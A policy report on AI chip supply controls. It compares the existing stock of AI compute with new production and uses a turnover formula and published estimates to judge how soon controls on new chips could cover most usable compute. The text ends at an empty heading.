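# Stock and flow in AI chip supply controls: does controlling new production stay decisive?

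## What are the stock and flow of AI chips, and which of them do controls act on?

AI chip supply controls are government limits on who can obtain the specialised processors that train and run AI models. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. With several allies, it also restricts the machines and components China would need to make such chips itself. Some proposals would go further by having governments keep a record of every chip from the factory onwards, or by requiring manufacturers to build in features that can disable a chip held by an unauthorised user.

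One argument for these measures starts from how fast AI computing capacity has grown. Chips made in the last few years provide more of it than all earlier chips combined. If that continues, whoever controls the production of new chips will soon control most of the world's usable AI computing power, and older chips that escaped the controls will matter less each year. Judging this argument requires distinguishing how much computing capacity exists, how much factories add, and how much of each a given rule can reach.

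### Counting AI chips

An AI chip is a data-center processor specialised for training or running AI models. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplications and additions, and AI chips perform a great many of them at once. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell series, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples. Huawei's Ascend series is a Chinese counterpart. The best-known Hopper chip, the H100, cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022. An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. Gaming cards can also run AI models, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "AI chip" only for high-end data-center chips.

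A simple count of chips would mislead, because a new model can do several times the work of an old one. Analysts therefore convert everything into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database of shipments, uses this conversion:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of that chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose the H100 as the unit because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It chose 8-bit arithmetic, which stores each number coarsely in eight binary digits, because the major laboratories now use it widely. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the capacity of all chips sold in recent years at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.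 Such figures are estimated from revenue, prices and press reports, and most of the 90% ranges behind them span a factor of about two.

The unit measures only a chip's rated arithmetic speed and, most obviously, leaves out memory. Nvidia's H200 differs from the H100 mainly in having 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* groups the two together. Yet memory can determine how much work a chip does. The chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis ran the same large model on two generations of Nvidia rack. In its *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, the newer rack produced up to 2.83 times as much text per chip at equal speed for each user, though the newer chip had only 1.5 times the memory and 1.5 times the 4-bit speed.

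The unit also obscures differences in number format. Halving the precision of the arithmetic roughly doubles a chip's speed, so the format used for counting hardly matters in most comparisons. It does matter when a designer speeds up one format more than the others, because a count based on 8-bit speed misses a gain in 4-bit work.

Interconnect, the links through which chips exchange data, also affects how much work chips can do. Li's *Inference Performance Index* (2026) compares chips by memory and inter-chip communication as well as raw speed. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports some of the index's figures, which put Nvidia's GB300 at about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100 and roughly 25 times its capacity for "agentic" work, in which a model carries out long tasks by itself. The same silicon handles about 1.9 times as much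 of that work in linked groups of 72 as in groups of eight.

So for this kind of work, an H100-equivalent count overstates the importance of the world's older chips relative to a GB300 by a factor of about ten. The bias can also run the other way. According to older figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, memory capacity doubles about every four years and computing speed every 2.3, so a count based only on speed would overstate the newer chips wherever memory was the bottleneck. H100-equivalents remain the best common measure for adding up chips of many makes, but they are a poor guide to what a particular set of chips can do.

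### Stock, flow and usable stock

The stock is all AI computing capacity that exists at a given moment. The flow is the capacity that factories produce in a given period, usually a quarter or a year. The usable stock is the part that still works and is worth the power and space to run.

Cars are a fair comparison. The stock is every car in the country, and the flow is the cars that factories produce this year. The usable stock excludes wrecks and cars that still run but cost more in fuel and repairs than their trips are worth. A law that requires seat belts in new cars changes the flow immediately, but it changes the stock only as fast as new cars replace or outnumber old ones. This is slow because one year's sales are small relative to the number of cars already on the road. AI chips are unusual because a year's production is large relative to everything already installed.

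Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the flow, measured by the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The nearest available figure for the stock is the running total of all chips shipped, which slightly overstates the usable stock. The sales database counts chips once they are ready for installation, which may be some time before they are switched on, and Epoch AI notes that some may never go into service. The database also does not subtract retired chips.

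Epoch AI argues that this shortcut barely matters. A chip probably lasts three to six years, and Epoch AI reckons that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if no chip ever wore out. The case for controlling production rests almost entirely on the same point, which holds only while the flow of new chips keeps growing fast.

### From design to data center

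An AI chip passes through many hands, and each control takes hold at a particular point along the way.

The first step in making an AI chip is designing it. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design AI chips, sometimes with help from other companies. For example, Google sets the overall architecture of its TPU, while the chip company Broadcom does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders. Most of the designers do not build the chips themselves.

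Chip factories need lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print features smaller than a virus. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of these machines. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates almost all of the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do an AI chip's arithmetic.

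A logic die is of little use without fast memory beside it. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of this high-bandwidth memory, which is the most expensive component of an AI chip and was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. They ship it to TSMC, which joins the memory and logic in a single package to make the finished chip.

AI chips run in servers. A common H100 server holds eight chips, and most Blackwell chips go into racks of 72. Nvidia sells some complete servers, and firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble many others. The servers finally go to data centers, where switches and cables connect them into clusters of thousands of chips. A data center as a whole draws roughly twice as much power as the chips inside it.

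A handful of firms take part in making any leading AI chip, and output grows only as fast as the slowest of them. Many more parties handle the chip after packaging. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), points out that designers often do not sell to the final user. A chip may go through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and every sale is a chance to divert it.

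### Where the controls take hold

Sastry and colleagues argue that hardware is an appealing way to govern AI partly because few companies are at the top of the chip supply chain and partly because chips are physical objects. A seller can withhold a chip from a buyer, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Both advantages are greatest before the chip is sold.

Export controls on finished chips apply after a chip is packaged or built into a server and before it reaches a foreign data center. The seller needs a licence, which the government can refuse. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the licensing system. Nvidia responded to the early rules by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market, the A800, the H800 and later the H20, and the US government then restricted those too. These controls change where new chips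 go but leave the global flow largely unchanged, so the chips still add to someone's stock.

Controls on chipmaking equipment and components act earlier in the supply chain, on the flow of chips that a restricted country could produce for itself. The United States and its allies restrict EUV machines, high-bandwidth memory and logic dies, which are all hard for China to make. As a result, Huawei builds its Ascend chips through a manufacturing chain separate from Nvidia's. The machines already installed in factories are also a stock. Factories can keep producing with them, so a ban on new machines limits how fast domestic output can grow more than it cuts output from existing plants.

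Production tracking follows chips from the factory onwards. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes the old method, in which employees watched over a production run, travelled with the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. Sastry and colleagues list an international registry of AI chips among the possible modern versions, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends pairing a central registry with remote checks of each chip's location. It is far easier to start a registry with new chips, nearly all of which come from one company's plants, than with old ones, which somebody would first have to find.

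Security features are designed into new chips and keep working after the chips are sold. The fullest outline of such features is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It proposes a hardened module on every high-performance AI chip that checks for current firmware (the chip's built-in software) and for an operating licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. The chip does not run without both. CNAS found that many of the parts were already in commercial use, but were not designed to withstand a well-equipped attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimated that closing this gap would take 18 months to four years.

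A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make a milder version compulsory. As introduced, it required security mechanisms on high-performance AI chips before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, from Senator Banks's office, carried a report that the Senate's annual defense bill would include the act, along with two other bills aimed at China's access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. Negotiations were still going on in mid-November.

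All four approaches act mainly on the flow, but they can also reach some of the existing stock. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It could therefore apply to an old chip that changes hands abroad, but not to one that stays where it is installed. Software could also extend controls to existing chips. CNAS suggests that firmware updates could bring an early form of operating licence to chips already exported, and IAPS judges software-only location checks to be feasible and fairly cheap. But the holder of a smuggled chip has a strong reason to refuse such an update.

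For chips already in place, governments need other methods, most of them slower and more laborious. They can inspect sites, require cloud companies to report who is renting computing capacity and for what, and look for large clusters, since these need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. The Bureau of Industry and Security already uses trade data, intelligence, tips and checks on overseas buyers. Feldgoise describes its realistic aim as breaking up large smuggling rings, since preventing all smuggling is impossible.

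CSET compared five ways of establishing where a chip is: physical inspection, mail-in inspection, video inspection, inventory software and geolocation. Only physical inspection and one form of geolocation met its standards. That form times a signal from the chip to trusted servers and back, which shows the farthest the chip could be from them. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than the timed signal did. CSET still wants inspectors for follow-up. Rehman adds that visits on a predictable schedule give the owner time to move the evidence, so they have to be random or come at very short notice.

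If control over production eventually brings most of the stock under control, governments can avoid much of the harder work of searching for existing chips. When a control begins, it covers none of the stock, which consists entirely of pre-control chips, made before the rule applied. Coverage rises as controlled chips arrive and old ones drop out of use. Leakage to excluded users and production beyond the control's reach both limit it. The controllable share is the fraction of usable stock that was made under the control and has stayed within it. Control over production is durable if, years later, that share still amounts to most of the usable compute. This test measures only proportion, so a control could pass by covering 95% of usable compute even if the remaining 5% were enough for a dangerous project.

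## How does the argument for controlling production run, and who disputes it?

The argument that control over production will prove durable has four premises and a conclusion. Each has its own weak point.

1. The stock of AI computing capacity grows several-fold a year, so recent chips soon outweigh all earlier ones. If growth slows, older chips keep their weight for longer.
2. Power in AI depends on one's share of the compute in use at the time. If some fixed amount of compute is enough to do serious harm, a falling share offers little comfort.
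3. A few companies in a few allied countries make nearly all AI chips. Rising Chinese output could change that.
4. Governments can attach controls to new chips, and the controls go on working after the sale. Smuggling and tampering both threaten this.
5. Therefore, whoever controls production soon controls most of the usable compute. Even people who accept the premises may dispute the word "soon".

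The conclusion follows from the premises about growth, concentration and controls. The premise about shares is instead the reason to think that controlling most of the compute should be enough. A critic can therefore accept every figure on growth and market share and still reject the policy by disputing this last premise.

This argument has no standard statement, so readers have to piece it together from work published between 2023 and 2026, most of it on narrower topics.

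### Where the parts come from

The idea that old chips will fade in importance appears early in Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which describes how governments could check one another's compliance with rules on large training runs. Inspectors would monitor chip factories, and a directory would record who owned each chip. These measures would miss chips already sold, but Shavit suggested that these chips might gradually become less important with Moore's Law, the tendency for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Today's argument relies on a faster decline, because factories now make many more chips each year as well as better ones.

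Three months after Shavit's paper, the compute-governance researcher Lennart Heim argued that concentrated production makes broad control possible. In Wiblin and Harris's *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (2023), an interview for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said that telling Nvidia or TSMC to build in safeguards would cover most compute. Strictly, it would cover most new compute, and Heim did not say how long it would take to cover most compute overall.

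Two reports from early 2024 supplied much of the case for premises 3 and 4. Sastry and colleagues stressed that chips are physical goods from few suppliers, and pointed out that large clusters are hard to hide and chips are easy to count. They also warned that the concentration of the supply chain could change. CNAS argued that because a handful of allied countries contain the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips, only those countries need to agree for every such chip to carry a control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a proposed group of chip-producing states, which could require location checks, limits on networking and remote shut-off.

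Such rules could cover only a tiny share of chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

The most explicit account of the timing comes from Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They propose adding a tamper-resistant processor to AI hardware, which would check that the owner was keeping to agreed rules. Manufacturers cannot build such a processor into chips that already exist, so Petrie and Aarne asked how long new chips would take to displace the old ones. They added two estimates:

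1–4 years to change all leading chip designs + 2.7–3.9 years for the older chips to drop out = 3.7–7.9 years

The second estimate draws on an Epoch AI study of Nvidia's installed computing power. If the manufacturers had started work when the report appeared in April 2025, the change would be complete between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Petrie and Aarne say that slower growth in compute would lengthen the wait, and they doubt that growth can keep its pace after 2030, when AI would begin to need a significant fraction of the world's electricity. Their figures apply only to developing the most advanced models. Chips that are no longer competitive for that purpose can still do a great deal of other work.

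Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that governance "must govern the margin of new compute entering the ecosystem" but need not cover every chip. He says the ungoverned fraction will then fall as new hardware spreads. He compares this with the phase-outs of leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which allowed old equipment to stay in use for years while holding new production to a stricter standard. He concedes that a significant fraction of the world's compute would stay outside the rules during the transition.

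None of this establishes that shares of compute matter more than absolute amounts. That premise fits best in writing about rivalry between states. CNAS (2026) argues that chip production now limits how fast anyone can add compute, so each chip that goes to China is one fewer for American companies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls compute the dominant factor in AI performance and proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. The comparison supports tight control of chips, but it fits badly with the premise about shares, because a group with enough uranium for a bomb is dangerous however much more its rivals have.

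### Fast growth as a reason to hurry

O'Gara and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same growth. Manufacturers are making ever more chips without built-in controls, and each year of delay adds to the stock of these chips, which are harder to govern. O'Gara and colleagues therefore consider major changes to chip design less promising, because these could take several years to reach production, and put a high value on anything that owners or governments can retrofit to existing chips.

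The two positions are compatible, because one concerns the share of chips that are ungoverned and the other concerns how many there are. Suppose the stock and yearly output both keep growing 2.5-fold a year, and governments introduce a control one year late. The ungoverned pool is then about 2.5 times as large as it would have been, which matters to anyone worried about what those chips could do by themselves. New chips still exceed that pool just as quickly once the control begins, so for anyone concerned only with shares, the delay loses one year.

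Petrie and Aarne seem to see merit in both arguments. Despite their displacement estimate, they want their system ready for large-scale use by 2027, because AI development after 2030 may still run on data centers built before then.

### Is a majority of compute enough?

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Heim, doubted that control of large computers would matter for long. Training methods keep getting more efficient, so a model that needs a supercomputer today will need much less compute later. If the trends of 2023 continued, Wiblin expected people to be able to train really dangerous models at home in about ten years. Heim replied that the largest actors would still have better models than everyone else and could use them for defence. His answer depends on the premise about shares, and works only if a big lead in compute lets defenders stop whatever an attacker can do with much less.

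Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) extend the objection in *How to Catch a GPU*. They divide enforcement of an AI treaty into keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding chips that already exist. They think governments could track new chips today, because so few companies make them, and could halt production if tracking failed. Governments would then need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began.

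Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail before either of the other tasks as the compute needed for a violation falls. Satellites can reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Sales records help only partly. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data, between hundreds of thousands and a few million have no known owner. A hidden group of old chips could break the treaty once its combined computing power passed the threshold, regardless of its share of the world's stock.

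This also limits Gomes's comparison with CFCs. CFC damage grows with the total amount released, so a ban on new production reduces it even while old refrigerators leak. If danger from AI begins at some minimum amount of compute, a falling share of old chips reduces the danger only when the old chips themselves stop working or become too few to reach that minimum.

### Will production stay concentrated, and will the controls hold?

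Even if shares are the right measure, a country could escape the controls by making its own chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that compute is a useful point of control for now but notes that domestic chip production could remove it. Controls may even speed up the move to domestic production. CNAS warned in 2024 that far-reaching export controls risked driving American companies out of chip supply chains, and Sastry and colleagues listed the incentive to build separate supply chains among the risks of governing compute.

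Because of this problem, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would treat chips and factories differently. Members could normally buy AI chips, but purchases of chipmaking equipment would carry no presumption of approval. AI chips typically last only a few years, so chips that escape control are a temporary problem. A factory that escapes control is more serious because it can keep producing replacements for many years. The drafters particularly fear that a country will join, build its own supply chain and then withdraw.

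Controls on new chips can also fail after the sale. By December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that, as Gomes recounts, smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. At the H100's release price, that is around 4,700 chips. This is a negligible share of the world's stock, but it is close to the 5,000-chip threshold above which Heim wanted governments to register holders.

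Nobody has directly counted the chips smuggled into China, so Epoch AI estimates the total from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and evidence of smuggled chips for sale in China. Every successfully smuggled chip must go through both steps, so each kind of evidence gives a separate estimate of the total.

Tampering could do more damage than smuggling. Smugglers move chips one shipment at a time, while a flaw in a chip's built-in software might let users remove the controls from every chip of that model at once. Heim's example was a limit that Nvidia put on its gaming cards to make them worse at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The limit worked well at first, but then Nvidia accidentally released software that removed it, hackers stole some of the company's source code, and users eventually got round the restriction. Nvidia knew exactly what pattern of computation to detect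 for Ethereum mining. AI work is much more varied, so forbidden uses would be harder for a control to recognise.

Dedicated security hardware would be stronger, but its record is also discouraging. One expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said that security researchers had broken every hardware security module (a component designed to protect secret keys) they had got hold of. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to resist tighter security, because if the same chip both runs a workload and verifies it, security improvements may mean delaying or redesigning the whole product.

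These are reasons to doubt that a control will last, but they do not prove that it cannot. Controls that work inside the chip are meant to give the most detailed oversight, but they depend on the chip's own defences, unlike a rule that keeps chips out of a country.

### Does chip policy act too slowly to matter?

The critic who started a 2025 online debate about the word "soon" thought that chip policy would matter little whether AI advanced quickly or slowly. If AI advanced very fast, policies on factories and power plants would come too late, since they would have no effect before 2028. If it advanced gradually, chips would end up wherever they were most profitable, and the countries that made the best use of AI would benefit most, whoever produced the hardware. Export controls would act like a tax, raising prices without stopping the trade.

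One participant defended the premise about shares directly, answering that controls do not have to stop every chip. If the United States kept ten times as much compute as China, the participant argued, it could run ten times as many AI agents even if the two countries' models were equally good.

Erich Grunewald, co-author of a 2023 CNAS report on chip smuggling, objected that the critic had lumped together controls with very different delays. He estimated that controls on chips begun in 2025 could start to affect Chinese models in 2027, while controls on chipmaking equipment would take until around 2030. Equipment controls take longer because they act through factories that China has yet to build or equip, but their effects could last well into the 2030s or even the 2040s. Grunewald expected China to lack EUV machines for at least another five years, and so to make fewer chips, at higher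 cost and with worse performance.

The critic conceded that export controls on chips would probably matter and that chips were less interchangeable than assumed in the original argument, but did not accept that policy on chip production would matter in time. Some of the forecasters Grunewald cited expected superhuman AI programmers by about 2029, and on that schedule a control that begins to work in 2030 would miss the critical period.

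Grunewald's delays differ in kind from Petrie and Aarne's, but together they give a rough timetable. A limit on chip exports might take two years to begin affecting the models a country can build, and a limit on equipment might take five. Features built into new chips would take roughly four to eight years to reach nearly all the hardware used at the frontier.

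## How soon do new chips make up most of the stock?

How soon new chips make up most of the stock depends mainly on how fast the stock grows, and can be calculated with a short formula. Numbers below without a named source are this report's own calculations.

### The basic formula

Suppose the world has 10 million H100-equivalents when a control begins, the stock triples every year, and nobody retires a chip. After one year the stock is 30 million, and the 20 million new chips make up two-thirds of it. After two years the stock is 90 million, and new chips make up eight-ninths of it.

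More generally, if the stock grows by a factor g each year, it is g^T times its original size after T years. The quantity of old chips has not changed, so their share is 1/g^T, also written g^(−T). The rest is new:

share of the stock made since the control began = 1 − g^(−T)

The original size of the stock cancels out, so the timing is the same whether the world has 1 million chips or 100 million when the control starts.

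New chips make up half of the stock once the stock has doubled, which takes one doubling time. They make up 90% once the stock is ten times its original size, which takes about 3.3 doubling times. Getting from 90% to 99% takes another 3.3.

| Growth of the stock per year (g) | New share after 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years | Time to reach 50% | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
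| 3.3 | 70% | 91% | 97% | 99.7% | 7 months | 1.9 years |
| 2.3 | 57% | 81% | 92% | 98% | 10 months | 2.8 years |
| 1.5 | 33% | 56% | 70% | 87% | 1.7 years | 5.7 years |
| 1.2 | 17% | 31% | 42% | 60% | 3.8 years | 12.6 years |

The two faster rates are published estimates from Epoch AI. The 3.3 figure is based on sales by all the major chip designers since 2022, and the 2.3 figure comes from a study of Nvidia chips alone that covers the period since 2019. The two slower rates are illustrations. Slower growth delays the 90% point, especially when growth is already low. Going from 3.3 to 2.3 delays it by ten months, while going from 1.5 to 1.2 delays it by about seven years.

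Epoch AI used the same arithmetic to check whether second-hand chips were distorting its Nvidia figures. If data centers typically keep a chip for three years before selling it, second-hand chips can make up at most 1/2.3³ of the total, or about a twelfth, at 2.3-fold annual growth.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that older chips would take 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier development. By the formula, if the stock grows 2.3-fold a year, new chips would make up 89% of it after 2.7 years and 96% after 3.9 years. Their estimate is therefore for nearly complete turnover, while new chips would become a majority of the stock in only ten months.

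The formula counts the wait from when production of the old kind of chip stops. For a built-in control, that is the day manufacturers sell their last chip without it. The Nvidia study found that a generation of chips usually falls below half of Nvidia's total about four years after its introduction. Those four years include a long period when Nvidia is still making that generation, so the finding is consistent with the formula's shorter wait.

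### Adding the retirement of old chips

Let δ be the yearly rate at which old chips drop out of use. A δ of 0.2 corresponds to an average life of five years. After T years a fraction e^(−δT) of the old chips remains, where e is about 2.718, and the stock as a whole is g^T times its original size. So:

share of old chips = e^(−δT) ÷ g^T = (g·e^δ)^(−T)

Retirement therefore lowers the old chips' share just as faster growth does. If chips last five years on average, e^δ is about 1.22, so a stock that grows 2.3-fold a year turns over as quickly as one that grows 2.8-fold a year without retirements.

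Here g is the stock's net growth rate, after subtracting retired chips. To sustain that rate, factories have to replace every retired chip as well as supply the growth, and the replacements are also new chips. Even a stock that had stopped growing would eventually turn over, but only as fast as its chips were retired.

Chip retirement makes much more difference when growth is slow. With 3.3-fold annual growth, an average chip life of five years means new chips reach 90% of the stock about three months sooner. With 1.2-fold growth, it cuts the wait from 12.6 years to 6.

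A constant rate is a simplification, since the rate at which chips drop out varies with age. Epoch AI's Nvidia study assumes that chips fail at an average age of five years, with a standard deviation of a year and a half, so few fail young. In a fast-growing stock, most chips are young when a control begins. At 2.3-fold growth, about 87% of pre-control capacity would still be running two years later under this assumption, compared with 67% at a constant rate. New chips would then make up 84% of the stock, rather than the 87% implied by a constant rate. After five years, the constant rate leaves more old chips running, but they make up less than 1% of the stock under either assumption.

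Chip lifetimes affect the size of the stock more than its growth rate. Epoch AI repeated its calculation with average lives of three and nine years. The growth rate was 2.3 both times, while the total rose from about 3 × 10²¹ to 4 × 10²¹ operations per second.

### Growth of sales and growth of the stock

The g in the formula is the growth rate of the stock, but many published growth rates are for sales, and the two are easy to confuse. For example, Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5-fold annual growth in quarterly sales appears under the headline "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months". Without the word "new", this would be a claim about the stock. Epoch AI does confuse the two with its 3.3 figure, which it calculated by fitting a trend to the computing power sold each quarter but describes in the headline as growth in total available capacity. The top row of the table is right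 only if sales and the stock grew at the same rate.

They need not be. A saver who doubles their monthly deposit does not double their balance that month. The growth of the stock over a year, before retirements, depends on how large the year's sales are compared with what already existed:

growth factor of the stock = 1 + (the year's sales ÷ the stock at the start of the year)

The growth rate of sales matters here only through its effect on the size of the year's sales.

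The two rates agree when sales have grown by the same factor for a long time. If each year's sales, F, are g times the previous year's, then all sales to date add up to:

F × (1 + 1/g + 1/g² + …) = F × g/(g − 1)

The total is then a fixed multiple of the latest year's sales, so both grow g-fold. Retirement at a constant rate changes the multiple but not the growth. When sales growth changes, the multiple is no longer fixed, and the stock's growth takes a few years to catch up.

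After a surge in sales, using sales growth to calculate the share of new chips in the stock gives too high a figure. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions grew at roughly sixfold a year in 2023. If the stock had been growing steadily at 2.3-fold a year before that, the previous year's sales would have made up 57% of it. Sales six times as large would add 3.4 times the existing stock, bringing the total to 4.4 times its earlier size. New chips would then make up 77% of the stock after a year, while putting six into the formula would give 83%.

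When sales growth slows, the error goes the other way. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the stock tripled during 2025, while newly installed compute was only 2.7 times the 2024 amount. These rounded figures imply that the stock grew nearly fourfold in 2024. If sales kept growing 2.7-fold a year, the stock's growth would slow to about 2.8-fold in 2026 and 2.7-fold in 2027, nearly matching sales growth.

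Comparing the stock at two dates gives the share of new chips, however unevenly the stock grew between them. If the stock is R times as large at the second date as at the first, and nobody has retired any chips, new chips make up 1 − 1/R of it. The stock tripled in 2025, so chips added that year made up two-thirds of it by December.

Sales also exceed the capacity in use because chips take time to install. Epoch AI puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. If chips take one quarter to install, about 16 million were running at that point, and if they take two quarters, about 12 million. Installation times vary. The cloud company CoreWeave reported about three months in May 2025, but only weeks by late that year.

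For a control on production, the installation delay is subtracted from T, because chips sold just before the control began keep arriving in data centers afterwards. At 3.3-fold annual growth, chips made under the control would make up 70% of all chips sold to date after one year. Their share of running chips would be only 59% if installation took three months, and 45% if it took six.

### What a year's delay costs

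Faster growth makes delay worse in one way but not in another. The table below starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and assumes that the stock triples every year and no chips are retired.

| Control begins | Pre-control chips (H100-equivalents) | New chips reach 90% of the stock | Pre-control share after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 20 million | after 2.1 years | 1.2% |
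| One year later | 60 million | after 3.1 years | 3.7% |
| Two years later | 180 million | after 4.1 years | 11% |

Each year of delay triples the number of chips made before the control starts, an increase of about 10% a month. New chips take 2.1 years to reach 90% of the stock whenever the control starts, so a year's delay postpones that point by only a year.

Even people who care only about shares have a reason to hurry, as the last column shows. Delaying the control by a year also triples the pre-control *share* on any given date after the control begins. Four years after the earlier start date, that share is 3.7% instead of 1.2%, which may not matter much. Two years after, it is 33% instead of 11%.

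If the stock grows more slowly, at 1.2-fold a year, delaying controls by a year adds only 20% to the pool of pre-control chips, but new chips then take 12.6 years to make up 90% of the stock.

For chips made under a control to make up 90% of the stock by the end of 2030, the control would have to cover all new chips by late 2028 if the stock triples each year, or by spring 2028 if it grows 2.3-fold a year. If the stock grows 1.5-fold a year, the control would have had to start by April 2025. At that rate, chips made under a control that began in January 2027 would make up only 80% of the stock by the end of 2030.

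*Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses chips that work only while their owners comply with agreed rules. It predicts that non-compliant data centers would "soon become useless" once inspectors had tracked down the factories and perhaps the older clusters. The arithmetic supports only the weaker conclusion that these data centers would soon be a small part of the world's capacity. They could still do as much work as before until their chips failed.

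The absolute number of old chips also determines how hard it is to deal with them directly. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect large quantities of recent chips to remain uncovered even if every new data-center AI chip must carry a control from some date. They propose using chipmakers' records to take a census of these chips, then recalling and retrofitting some of them. They think the census could achieve very high coverage fairly easily, because a few multinational companies hold the vast majority of these chips in a limited number of large data centers.

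Retrofitting half of the pre-control chips with the control halves the uncontrolled share at every later date, which is the same as starting the control one doubling time earlier. At 3.3-fold annual growth, that gains seven months, which hardly justifies a worldwide recall if only the share matters. At 1.2-fold growth, it gains nearly four years. Petrie and Aarne add that an attacker may find retrofitted hardware easier to separate from the chip than a built-in control, so some of the gain might not last.

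### What the formula assumes

The formula gives the share of chips that are new, which equals the controllable share only if the control covers every new chip and none of them leaks to excluded users. Suppose instead that it covers a fraction c of new production, and that a fraction ℓ of the covered chips leaks. If both fractions stay constant, then:

controllable share = c × (1 − ℓ) × (1 − g^(−T))

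However long governments wait, the controlled share of the stock can never exceed c × (1 − ℓ), where c is the share of new production the control covers and ℓ is the share of covered chips it loses. For illustration, a control that covers 90% of new production and loses 5% of the covered chips has a limit of 85.5%. If the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, this control would reach half of the stock in about nine months, compared with seven for a control without gaps. The gaps therefore make little difference at first, but the control would never reach 90% of the stock.

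In this example, fast growth also increases the number of new chips made outside the control. After two years, these would make up 13% of the stock, compared with 9% for pre-control chips. From then on, uncontrolled current production would be the main gap in the control, and replacing old chips would not close it. If uncontrolled factories also expanded faster than controlled ones, c would fall, and the controllable share of the stock could start to shrink after years of rising.

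The formula also treats all H100-equivalents as equally useful. Epoch AI found that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year when measured by 8-bit speed, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Chips added during that year would therefore make up 62% of the total on the first measure and 78% on the second. Where memory is the bottleneck, the formula could instead overstate the new chips' share.

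## How fast has the stock of AI compute grown and turned over?

Nobody keeps a register of the world's AI chips, so analysts estimate the stock from sales, dividing chip companies' quarterly revenue by the approximate price of a chip. Epoch AI has done this twice, first for Nvidia alone and then for all the main designers. It found fast growth both times, but the first study measured growth in the stock and the second measured growth in sales.

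### Nvidia's stock from 2019 to 2024

In early 2025, Epoch AI took its database of large AI clusters, which covered about 20% of Nvidia's data-center revenue, and scaled it up to match the full revenue, assuming the missing clusters used the same mix of chips. It then allowed three months for installation and subtracted chips that had probably failed.

Under this method, Nvidia's installed computing power grew 2.3-fold a year from 2019, with a 90% range of 2.2 to 2.5, reaching 3.9 × 10²¹ 16-bit operations per second by the end of 2024. That was equivalent to roughly 3.9 million H100s, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

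The estimate of the growth rate is more robust than the estimate of the total. Epoch AI did not know how fast chip prices fell, so it assumed 30% a year. Varying this from 10% to 40% left growth at 2.3-fold or 2.4-fold, but the total ranged from 3 × 10²¹ to 5 × 10²¹.

Growth also varied a good deal around the multi-year average. In the quarterly data behind the study, the installed stock grew only 1.7-fold in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, and 2.7-fold in 2024. Customers ordered H100s as fast as they could in 2023, but many of the chips arrived late that year and went into service in 2024.

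### Counting every designer's chips

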